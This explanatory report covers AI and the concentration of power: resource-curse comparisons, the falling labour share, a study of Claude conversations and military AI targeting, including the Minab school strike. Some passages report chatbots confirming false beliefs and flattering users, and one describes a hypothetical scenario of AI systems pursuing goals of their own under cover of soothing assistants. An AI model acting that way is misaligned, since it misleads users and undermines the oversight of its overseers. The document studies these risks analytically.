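The intelligence curse takes its name from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to grow more slowly and have more poverty. States that live on income from such resources are called rentier states. The Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, yet about 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Norway's oil fund holds over $300,000 per citizen. Mining provides about a third of the Congolese state's revenue, close to oil's share in Norway, so the share of revenue cannot explain the difference.

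A second pair of countries shows the same thing among dictatorships. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014 both had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. These figures are hard to reconcile with *Token Taxes*, which lists Oman among the rentier states where most citizens live in abject poverty.

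Eibl and Hertog argue that credible threats of revolt push rulers to share the money. Drago and Laine object that rulers can take back what they gave under threat, and that AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones would make revolt less threatening. They may be right, but their objection changes the argument. Citizens would then lose out mainly because they could no longer frighten the government, and only secondarily because it no longer relied on their taxes.

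According to Drago and Laine, Masi and Ricciuti found in 2019 that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but states that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway, for example, had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had capable officials and little corruption when it found oil. On this evidence, AI revenue is most dangerous where institutions are already weak. The comparison may still be too reassuring, because AI could replace the civil servants, judges and journalists who keep institutions honest, which oil never did in Norway.

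### The share of income that goes to workers

American employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), which cites the Commerce Department. The year 2026 is on track to be the only one since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

The fall in labor's share of income began long before today's AI. A different official measure, which goes back to 1947, fell from 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*) to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a speech in which the Federal Reserve's Barr dated the start of the decline to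 2001. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, the share dropped 0.9 percentage points, about twice its average fall for a whole year since 2000. Corporate profits jumped 9% in the same quarter, but one quarter is too short to separate AI's effect on profits from everything else that moves them.

Workers' share of national income can fall without lowering their pay, since they can earn more from a larger total. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in all twelve industrialised economies it covers, the labour share is above the level at which wages would be highest. On that estimate, technology that reduced the share would raise wages. The same paper warns of political danger if workers own little of the capital, and gives Norway as a case where public ownership avoided it. Who owns the capital that earns the rest of national income matters more to people's influence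 than whether the labour share is 52% or 49%.

### What people hand over to a chatbot

Sharma and colleagues looked for a more personal kind of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. After an automatic screening, an AI model rated three risks in conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe: that the chatbot would confirm a false belief, that the user would leave a moral judgement to it, and that the user would let it make a personal decision or write a personal message.

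Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted belief, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 cases a day. With moderate cases included, the combined rate for all three dangers was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% in those about society and culture, and less than 1% in those about software development. In 0.018% of conversations, users showed signs of having acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the chatbot wrote and then regretting it. Some said, "It wasn't me." The true rate is probably higher, since people who regret a message may never return to tell the chatbot.

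In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the chatbot had changed or because different people were leaving ratings. Users gave the moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average, but much less often than average when they showed regret about what they had done.

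This is good evidence that some people hand over personal judgements and like doing so. The exact rates are less certain. The grading model came within one level of human graders over 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale it could still often confuse mild with moderate. The connection to political influence is weaker still, since someone who asks how to word a message to an ex-partner has the same vote as before. Sharma and colleagues give a closer example, in which a person who cares about a forest but has no time lets an AI write their public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates their view, the authorities don't learn what this person thinks, even though they consulted the public. The study did not measure how often that happens.

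### If people still own everything and can still vote

Davidson finds the economic part of the argument unconvincing. AI may end human wages, but if AI systems earn no wages either, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn money, people could tax it at more than 50%. Because a small fraction of people own most capital, Davidson expects power to become highly concentrated, but doesn't expect everyone to lose it. In rough notes written after a couple of days with the paper, Davidson guesses that all humans losing power while AI reliably does what people intend is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what people intend.

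Kulveit replied that both ownership and taxation depend on a state that enforces them. Workers who lose their savings can earn more, but people who live entirely on investments or state payments have no other income if those stop. Formal titles can also outlast the power that came with them. Britain's tax office still collects money in the King's name, although the King now has little say in how the country spends it. Another participant pointed out that English and French kings lost their power through rebellion and execution. The royal example is therefore poor evidence that people won't notice they are losing power.

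Voting may preserve people's influence better than the argument implies. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work, and a party that tried to end this spending would lose the next election. But pensioners have working relatives and live in states that still need workers, so they are an imperfect test of a society in which hardly anyone works.

If Davidson is right, a few people would rule permanently, instead of everyone losing influence for good. That distinction matters for estimating the chance that humanity as a whole loses control, but everyone outside the few would still lose influence. Davidson also suggests spreading ownership by having the state give everyone money from AI taxes, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. Citizens would then have an income that did not depend on a new political decision every year.

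### An AI on every citizen's side

The same technology could help people defend themselves. A tenant could get expert legal advice, and a voter could have an assistant that read the whole budget and flagged what affected their town. Davidson thinks many oversight problems could disappear if everyone had an AI that actively represented their political interests. Drago and Laine also want AI that answers to individual users.

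Kulveit responds by asking whom the government's own AI would serve. If it serves the state as an institution, ministers may end up approving whatever it produces. If it serves the president personally, a republic starts to turn into a dictatorship. Davidson thinks ministers would probably notice and change the AI's goals. That seems fair, but it is less reassuring for citizens, whose assistants would have to match whatever the government and large companies were using.

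Citizens would also have to want an assistant that told them unwelcome things. The high ratings Sharma and colleagues found suggest that companies could profit from flattery. However, responses that took over the user's judgement did not become much more or less common when the researchers selected answers with a model of the kind Anthropic uses in training. The pull towards flattery may be weaker than users' ratings alone suggest, although this test used artificial conversations.

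### Can law restrain the competition?

Companies replace people partly because their rivals do, and a law that binds all of them removes that reason. Davidson adds that there are few leading AI companies and few leading states, so they should be able to reach agreements. A slow process also gives people time to see what is going wrong. Jedlička similarly complains that gradual scenarios leave out resistance and corrective feedback.

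A co-author replied that agreements require the parties to divide the gains, and no division is obviously right. Some leaders might also accept a deal that keeps them rich and powerful for a hundred years and then lets their AI systems do as they please. Others would have to take similar deals to keep up.

To test the critique, Davidson also built the most plausible version of the scenario he could. In it, about 20 companies sell AI systems that serve their users a little but mostly pursue worthless goals of their own. People adopt beliefs that excuse this and prefer assistants that play down the danger. Davidson found the scenario coherent and more convincing than expected, but still unlikely.

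The legal remedy is hard to time, because voters and workers can demand such laws most effectively while the economy still needs people, which is when the laws seem least urgent. Workers still receive about half of American income, and corporate taxes are a small part of government revenue in most rich countries, so people still have most of that leverage.

### Bad, or beyond repair?

Disempowerment is existential only if it is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats it as permanent when people no longer have any realistic means of restoring their influence. Low wages, manipulative media and an unresponsive government could last for decades without removing those means.

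Drago and Laine's best case is a much richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but nobody without capital can change anything. If citizens could still vote to redistribute that capital, their loss of influence would not be permanent. Davidson argues that handing decisions to AI could be a great improvement, provided that the AI shares people's goals, because humans are often selfish and incompetent. Kulveit and colleagues fear that an economy that no longer served people could put the food, land and energy they need to other uses, which might even lead to extinction.

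The economic argument is much better at explaining why people might lose influence than why they could never win it back. A government that gets less revenue from workers has less reason to listen to them, but the drop in revenue doesn't stop them from voting it out or rising against it. For the loss to become permanent, something has to block both. In the past, a ruler who wanted to do that needed many people willing to use force against their fellow citizens.

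## What do armed forces use AI for, and what do people still decide?

Armed forces still need people in order to use force, but they need fewer people for the work that leads up to it. In most documented cases, AI searches, sorts and recommends, and a person gives the order. How much that person really decides depends on what they know about the target and how long they have to check it.

### One target from start to finish

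Suppose an air force is hunting for missiles, and its satellites photograph trucks arriving at a shed outside a town. The shed is invented, but a planned strike on it would go through roughly these stages:

| Stage | What AI can do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Sort satellite images, drone video and intercepted messages, and match them to places on a map | Choose where to point the sensors |
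| Detection | Mark the trucks and compare them with known missile carriers | Judge whether they really are missile carriers |
| Nomination | Summarise reports on the shed, suggest coordinates and a weapon, rank the shed against other targets | Put the shed forward as a target |
| Legal and civilian-harm checks | Search the list of places that forces must not strike, estimate the reach of the blast | Establish who uses the shed, advise whether the expected civilian deaths would be excessive |
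| Approval | Display the file | Order or refuse the strike |
| Strike | Steer the weapon | Launch it, and call it off if the weapon allows |
| Assessment | Compare images from before and after | Work out what the strike destroyed and whom it killed |

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before the machine takes it. But a commander who approves a strike on a shed sees only a file about it. Suppose the file calls the shed a missile store because an analyst wrote that ten years ago, and the shed has since become a clinic. The lawyer who reviews the strike then weighs a military gain that doesn't exist against a number of civilians that is far too low, and a missile that hits its coordinates exactly destroys the clinic.

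Different kinds of AI make different mistakes. Image-recognition software, which learns from labelled pictures, may mistake a bus for a launcher. A language model's summary of reports may include a claim that none of them supports. The unsupported claim is harder to spot, because a reviewer has to check the summary against the reports to find it.

The time available also varies. If a launcher may drive off in ten minutes, staff have to finish the same checks before then. Air-defence crews facing an incoming missile have only seconds, so some of their systems can fire automatically unless someone intervenes.

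### Maven and the war with Iran

The US Department of Defense started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The software company Palantir builds today's version, the Maven Smart System. This decision-support system puts many kinds of data on one map and lets staff take a target from detection to strike in a single program. In a 2024 study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven nearly matched the output of a team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The extra people on the larger team read, compared and passed on information, and each of them could have noticed that something looked wrong.

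Official statements about AI in the 2026 campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, are brief. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and insisted that humans approved the strike on Minab discussed below, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. The military also said it struck 6,000 targets in the first two weeks, about 430 a day, according to doc.surf's *2026 Minab school attack*, a copy of a wiki article.

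Maven helped to identify targets for the campaign, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. The New York Times (2026) describes how Maven works with Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, has been in dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its technology. These press reports don't state how many of the 6,000 targets AI proposed or how often officers rejected its proposals. Without a rejection rate, it is hard to tell how carefully people considered the strikes they are said to have approved.

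The wiki article also credits Maven with producing 1,000 target packages in an hour, but this may well be a goal misreported as a capability. Probasco's study describes 1,000 decisions an hour as a goal the Corps set for itself, a goal that included decisions to dismiss a target.

### Gaza, Ukraine and China

Israel's military uses an AI system called the Gospel to suggest targets, mainly buildings, and has publicly described how it speeds up target production. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that a machine produced 100 targets a day during the fighting in 2021, whereas staff had previously produced 50 a year.

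The dispute is mostly about another system, Lavender. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published accounts from six anonymous intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that a sample check had found it wrong about 10% of the time. If that rate held for everyone marked, about 3,700 people were marked by mistake. The officers also said that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

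The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The two accounts conflict on what Lavender is, but they conflict less than they seem to on what reviewers did, because officers under pressure could spend 20 seconds on a target even if the rules require an independent examination. Times recorded by the system would settle how long reviewers spent on each target.

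Foreign companies supply some of the technology. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off certain cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after the Guardian reported that Israel was using the company's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls.

In Ukraine, AI mostly acts after a person has chosen the target. Jamming often breaks the radio link between a drone and its pilot in the last few hundred metres. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works, and software on the drone follows the vehicle until impact. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, estimated in 2025 that such autonomy raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. That year the company Auterion said it would deliver 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine under a Pentagon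 contract.

A drone like this would become an autonomous weapon if its software could search for a new vehicle after losing the first. The hardware might be identical, so an outside inspector could not tell the difference by taking the drone apart. Even when a pilot has chosen the target, nobody can call off the attack once the link is lost.

There is less evidence about China because its armed forces have not fought a war since 1979, so outsiders rely on contracts, patents, research papers and arms fairs. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown a self-driving military vehicle that runs on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would have taken human planners 48 hours. This is good evidence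 of what China's military wants, but not of what its officers would let a machine do in a war.

### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school was next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. It had already decided to close because of the war, but many parents had half an hour or less to collect their children.

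Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, including 123 children. Yeung's CNN report *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (2026) gives at least 156, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Early reports gave higher figures, up to about 180. In April the local prosecutor reduced Iran's count from 168 to 156, after investigators used DNA tests to identify many of the victims.

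The New York Times reported on 11 March that a preliminary American military inquiry had found that the United States was responsible for the attack and that the weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile. The Washington Post (2026) confirmed the main finding with its own sources. As of June, according to Airwars, the government had said publicly only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the base.

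The most likely cause is an outdated record. According to CNN reporting relayed by Particle.news, a database of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, still listed the building as a military site although it had been a school for years. The entry passed through the military system to US Central Command, Cooper's headquarters, which produced the coordinates for the strike. TRT World's account of the Times investigation says the building had sports fields painted on the asphalt and bright blue and pink walls. Investigators were trying to find out why nobody had corrected the entry during several layers of checks.

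In July, Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cited CNN's sources as saying that senior commanders approved strikes in Iran even though software had flagged the intelligence on possible targets as badly out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school. The alerts were part of the Pentagon's own program for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The sources are anonymous, but their account fits earlier reports of outdated data.

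Whether AI contributed is unproven. The former officials and others who spoke to the news site Semafor blamed people, not an algorithm, according to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026). On the other side, a Ukrainian drone developer interviewed for Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) sees in Minab a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. At least three versions are compatible with the public facts:

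- AI took the old entry and proposed the school as a target.
- People had already put the school on a list, and AI only ranked the list or prepared the file.
- AI never handled this target, but it helped to set a pace at which commanders stopped waiting for checks.

The first two would leave traces in the system's records, which investigators could read. The third is much harder to test, because commanders rushed and were misled by old data long before language models existed. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Planners had the wrong address for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases that should have caught the error still listed the embassy at its former site.

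The last stage, assessment, has also gone badly. Within a week analysts had completed the first two of the three standard reviews, which establish what the strike hit. The third, in which the DIA usually examines all the available intelligence, had not begun by early July, according to Cohen's sources. They said that Central Command had also shared the investigators' interview findings with only a handful of officers, although commanders still striking Iran could have used them to avoid repeating the mistake. But one American official told CNN that an independent inquiry had replaced the third review and needed more time because the failures went back years. Associated Press (2026) found no final public accounting more than 120 days after the strike, and senators complained that they had not received the report investigators reportedly submitted in April.

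A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States committed the war crime of "launching an indiscriminate attack". Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), which quotes this finding, says the mission rejected the idea that missiles meant for the base had hit the school by accident. This matches the American finding that the building itself was the target, but it doesn't show that anyone knew it was a school. The mission's charge is recklessness, according to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), and reasonable grounds are a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

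The legal problem exists whether or not AI was involved. The law of war requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take those precautions. The US Congress had created an office to prevent accidental strikes on civilians, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had scaled it back dramatically, as Michigan Public (2026) reported.

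### When people trust the machine too much

According to CNN, officers at Minab overrode a warning from their own software. Most research on people and military AI concerns the opposite mistake, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead someone to act on a false alarm, or to overlook a danger because the machine raised no alarm.

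American Patriot air-defence systems misidentified two friendly aircraft as missiles during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In March a Patriot's software classified a British Tornado jet as a missile aimed at radars, and the crew fired, killing both airmen. In April Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy Hornet that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust its software.

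The Board's figures also show why this trust was dangerous. In 30 days the Patriots faced nine enemy ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. If, for illustration, the software had recognised every missile and mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised nine true alarms and about four false ones. Nearly a third of the alarms would have been for friendly aircraft. A crew correctly told that the system was 99.99% accurate on friendly flights would still have had good reason to doubt any particular alarm.

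In 2024 the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published the largest experiment on the subject in a security setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after hearing advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and the researchers varied how reliable they said the adviser was. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little about AI relied on its advice too much, and this bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

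This suggests that a short introductory course could make officers worse at judging AI, by moving them from suspicion to misplaced confidence. But the participants were members of the public who risked nothing by being wrong, and the study compared people who already differed in knowledge rather than training people and measuring the change.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested a decision closer to that of killing someone. Their participants briefly saw images of people marked as enemies or civilians, said which they had seen, and decided whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot then gave its opinion, which was random. The researchers had told participants that the robot could be wrong, but when it disagreed, they changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

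Professional training helps, but not enough. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified only 20% correctly when it was wrong. Reading a scan is like reading a satellite image in that the evidence is ambiguous, the expert sees many cases, and most of the advice is good. Trained officers would probably do better than the public in Holbrook's study, but they are unlikely to be immune to bad advice.

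### What can someone check in 14 minutes?

An invented example shows how little time a person in the loop may have. Suppose that AI nominates 1,000 targets in a day and 20 people check them, each working one 12-hour shift. Together they have

20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes

or 14.4 minutes for each nomination, if nobody eats or stops to ask a colleague. If the rules require two people to check each target separately, each of them gets 7.2 minutes.

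In 14 minutes a reviewer can check that the coordinates match the building in the picture, search the no-strike list, read the dates on the intelligence and open the latest satellite image, where they might notice a painted sports field. They can't order a new image, watch for a day to see who comes and goes, or track down the analyst who wrote the original entry. If they discover that the file is out of date, they don't have time to update it. They can only refuse or delay the target, which takes some courage if everyone else is approving one every quarter of an hour.

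Spending the time unevenly would help. If 900 nominations are simple and take five minutes each, the other 100 can have 99 minutes each. But someone has to decide which are simple. If the software sorts them by its confidence, a wrong entry that looks complete will get the five-minute review. The school at Minab might have looked like an easy case because it was a fixed building listed for years as part of a military site.

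At the pace of the Iran campaign, about 430 strikes a day, the same 20 people would have 34 minutes for each target struck, and less if they also reviewed targets that commanders rejected. The real number of reviewers may be very different. Reviewers also may not use all the time they have. The Israeli officers described spending 20 seconds on each name, and at that pace one person could approve all 1,000 targets in under six hours.

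Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses told the US Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions that AI helps make. The example partly supports them. Fourteen minutes can be enough for a real review of some targets, but even a two-hour review can be a formality if the reviewer has no independent information or no power to refuse.

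### The case that AI protects civilians

People misidentify targets even without AI. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members, convinced that they were under attack, reported that it was descending towards them. In August 2021 an American drone crew in Kabul followed a white car for about eight hours, mistook its driver, an aid worker, for a bomber, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Watching for longer did not correct the mistake, because the observers interpreted each new thing they saw as confirmation.

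Software doesn't get frightened or bored. Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of the research organisation CNA argued in 2022 that armed forces could use AI to reduce civilian harm, for instance by warning that people have entered the area of a planned strike or that a crew has mistaken one vehicle for another. AI could also compare every building in a target database with new images each night, a job too large and dull for people to do well. Such checks might have caught the Minab error years before the war. Better guidance can also reduce harm, because a drone that keeps track of its target is less likely to crash into a nearby house.

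Armies could also use the speed that worries critics to check targets more carefully. If AI saves staff hours of reading and the number of nominations stays at 100 a day, the 20 reviewers in the example have 144 minutes for each target. On this view, the danger comes from demanding more targets, and banning the software would leave armies with the old human process and all its mistakes.

This argument is right about what AI can do. Whether it does so depends on three quantities, which combine as follows:

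wrongful strikes = N × e × (1 − c)

The number of wrongful strikes depends on how many targets are nominated, what share of the nominations are wrong, and what share of those errors reviewers catch. Suppose a force without AI makes 100 nominations a day, 4% of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 90% of the errors. It carries out 0.4 wrongful strikes a day. Then AI halves the share of wrong nominations to 2%. If nothing else changes, wrongful strikes also fall by half. But if the force uses AI to make 1,000 nominations a day, and its hurried reviewers catch only 70% of the errors, it carries out six wrongful strikes a day, fifteen times as many as it did without AI.

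Using AI to speed up a military campaign might sometimes save lives overall by ending the war sooner. Showing this would require evidence about the whole war, not just a low error rate for each target.

Minab also shows the limit of using software to protect civilians. If CNN's sources are right, the military already had a tool that did part of this job, but commanders could ignore it. A stronger design would block approval of a strike until a named person had confirmed the target with recent evidence. This would work because commanders couldn't ignore the check, though they would dislike it for the same reason.

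Armed forces could measure all three quantities. They would need to record, for each nomination, whether AI proposed it, how old the intelligence was, how long each reviewer spent and what they changed, and link these records to an independent investigation of who died. To find out how often reviewers catch errors, they could secretly insert false nominations into the queue and, before any strike, remove those that reviewers approved. Airport security does something similar by projecting images of fake weapons onto scanned luggage.

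The comparison would have to use similar targets, because commanders may give AI the easy ones. To detect a fall in wrongful strikes from 1% to 0.5% with the usual statistical standards, researchers would also need about 4,700 strikes with AI and as many without. At the pace reported from Iran, American forces carry out that many in about three weeks, so there would be enough cases. But the forces being studied hold the records. Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn's *Questions for Congress* (2026) sets out what legislators should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the safeguards against civilian harm.

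## Which democratic controls over the armed forces does AI weaken?

Armed forces hold the records of their own mistakes, so someone outside them needs the power to demand those records and act on them. Democracies rely on six main controls: the legislature's power to authorise war, its power over military spending, its access to information, review by courts, scrutiny by the press, and voters' reluctance to see their own soldiers killed. AI could weaken all six, though the evidence is much better for some than for others and comes almost entirely from the United States.

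### The power to authorise war

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often used force without seeking its approval. In 1973, Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto. The law rests on the view that Congress has the primary authority to send forces into hostilities (Blane, 2025). A president who does so without authorisation must report to Congress within 48 hours and withdraw the forces within 60 days unless Congress approves.

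The time limit determines which side has to win a vote. If it applies, the president needs a majority in both houses to continue an operation after day 60. Otherwise, opponents have to pass a resolution ending the operation, and if the president vetoes it, they need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can sustain the veto and keep the operation going.

Whether the limit applies depends on the word "hostilities", which the law does not define. The House committee behind the law preferred that word to "armed conflict" because it was somewhat broader, according to Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration’s Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution*. Two years later, government lawyers read it more narrowly, to require that American units be actively exchanging fire with an enemy.

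In 2011 American forces stayed in NATO's air campaign in Libya past the 60-day limit. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended this in *Libya and War Powers* (2011), his testimony to a Senate committee. He argued that four features of the operation together kept it below the level of hostilities. In 2025 the Trump administration made a similar argument about air strikes on boats it accused of smuggling drugs in the Caribbean and the Pacific. By 2 November, the day before the limit expired, it had disclosed 15 strikes that killed 65 people.

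| Feature | Libya, 2011 | Boats, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Supporting role in a NATO operation with a United Nations mandate | An American campaign |
| Danger to American forces | No casualties, ground troops or active exchanges of fire | Ships launched drones from too far away for the boats' crews to hit back |
| Risk of escalation | Little chance of a wider ground war | Not part of the published argument |
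| Force used | A small share of the coalition's strikes | "Precise strikes", largely by drones |

Koh said that the conclusion might have been different if any of the four features had been missing. The 2025 argument seems to need only one of them. The government has not published its full reasoning, as the watchdog group POGO points out. But the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements to be regulated* quotes an unnamed official as saying that even on its broadest reading the law covers "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way". In both cases the government accepted that it was in an armed conflict but denied that there were hostilities, a distinction the Federation of American Scientists noted in the Libyan case. This reverses the House committee's reasoning, which was that "hostilities" was a broader term than "armed conflict".

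These operations show a legal route that AI could widen, but they used remotely piloted or conventional weapons, so they are not an effect of AI. A remotely piloted drone needs a crew and a working radio link, which limits how many a country can fly at once. Autonomous aircraft and boats could carry out a far larger campaign at no greater risk to the country that sent them. If danger to American forces is the test, such a campaign could kill thousands of people without starting the 60-day clock.

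Presidents have also argued that forces already in an area when fighting broke out were never "introduced" into hostilities, according to FCNL (2026), a Quaker lobbying group. Machines would make it easier to argue that no forces were introduced, since a lawyer could say that the president had sent no Americans.

Congress has not accepted this reasoning. In 2011 senators complained that it made them "irrelevant" (Los Angeles Times, *Senators turn up heat over legality of Libya action*, 2011), and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved a text stating that the Libyan operations, including drone strikes, were hostilities. Past practice also supports the senators' view. Presidents of both parties have reported strikes that put hardly any Americans at risk as hostilities, including cruise missile attacks on Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998 and on Syria in 2017 and 2018. Congress could settle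 the dispute by defining "hostilities", but a president could veto the definition.

### Do voters mind less when their own soldiers are safe?

A government that expects to lose soldiers has to persuade voters that the war is worth it. Critics of drones fear that weapons without crews remove this restraint, and the same fear applies to autonomous weapons. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, tested the fear about drones on a representative sample of 1,000 American adults and another 1,202 recruited online. Each participant read a mock news story in which the United States planned to attack al Qaeda bases in Yemen with drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers, chosen at random. They then rated the plan on a seven-point scale.

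In the representative sample, people who read about paratroopers had 28% lower odds of giving the plan their fullest support than people who read about drones, after adjustment for age, party and other characteristics. If 40% of the people who read about drones had given their fullest support, about 32% of those who read about paratroopers would have done so. Without the adjustment, the odds were 21% lower, which was only marginally significant. In the online sample, they were 35–37% lower. Most people supported the attack whatever the weapon, and Walsh and Schulzke doubt that shifts of this size often decide whether a country goes to war.

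Support for drones and for crewed aircraft did not differ significantly in either sample. In the story, the militants probably had no weapons able to hit aircraft, so pilots seemed almost as safe in the air as at a desk. The result may differ where an enemy can shoot back. AFCEA's *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts* reports a survey by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, in which almost 70% of respondents would send drones into contested territory, more than would send crewed aircraft. CNAS's own account adds that American experts and a sample of 263 people in India answered much as the American public did.

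These results suggest that uncrewed weapons would affect public support most in a war against a well-armed state. Walsh and Schulzke thought the drones of their time were too easy to shoot down to be much use in such a war. AI could change that by letting drones keep flying when the enemy jams their radio links, and by letting a few people direct so many drones that losses hardly matter. The political effect of drones could then be much larger than in the Yemen story, though none of these studies tested that.

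Voters care about more than their own soldiers. An early experiment described by *The American Prospect* found that possible civilian deaths reduced support for an attack more than possible military deaths did, though its sample was not random. Many people also dislike autonomous weapons in themselves. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, ranging from non-lethal advice to lethal force with no human control. The last was the least popular in every country.

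A government that announced a war fought by autonomous weapons might lose support because of those weapons. It could expect less public resistance to AI that chooses targets out of sight, because Jungherr and colleagues found no general opposition to military AI. The best predictor of support for military AI was a belief that AI benefits society, so people who like the AI they use at home or at work may become more willing to see armies use it. But the survey measured approval of different systems, not willingness to go to war, and respondents did not have to choose between an AI-run war and no war.

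### A black box inside another

*The Double Black Box* (Deeks, 2025), by a law professor and former White House lawyer, argues that AI makes it even harder for legislators and other overseers to get the information they need. The outer box is official secrecy, which hides national security decisions from most people. The inner box is the AI system, whose workings are hard to understand even for those allowed to examine it.

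Suppose a congressional committee investigates a strike on a convoy that turned out to be carrying farmers. If an analyst chose the target, members with security clearance can read the analyst's memo and question the analyst. If a model gave the convoy a high threat score, they may find only the score. Explaining it could require the training data, the version of the model used that day, and a specialist who knows both. The company that built the model may hold the data and that version, and the specialist may not have clearance.

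According to *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's book, Deeks expects legislators to struggle to learn why an AI weapon failed, how much autonomy it had, or whether AI helped write an intelligence report. Without these facts, they may not know which incidents to investigate. Government lawyers, who are supposed to stop illegal operations before they begin, have similar trouble tracing the data behind a system, especially when a contractor trained it.

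There is plenty of evidence for the outer box. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, describes how a 2024 presidential memorandum told agencies to list their riskiest uses of AI but didn't require them to show the list to Congress. In 2019 the Pentagon disclosed that no weapon had ever been required to go through its special review by senior officials for autonomous weapons, and in 2023 it declined to say whether that was still true. Congress has since required reports whenever the Pentagon waives the review.

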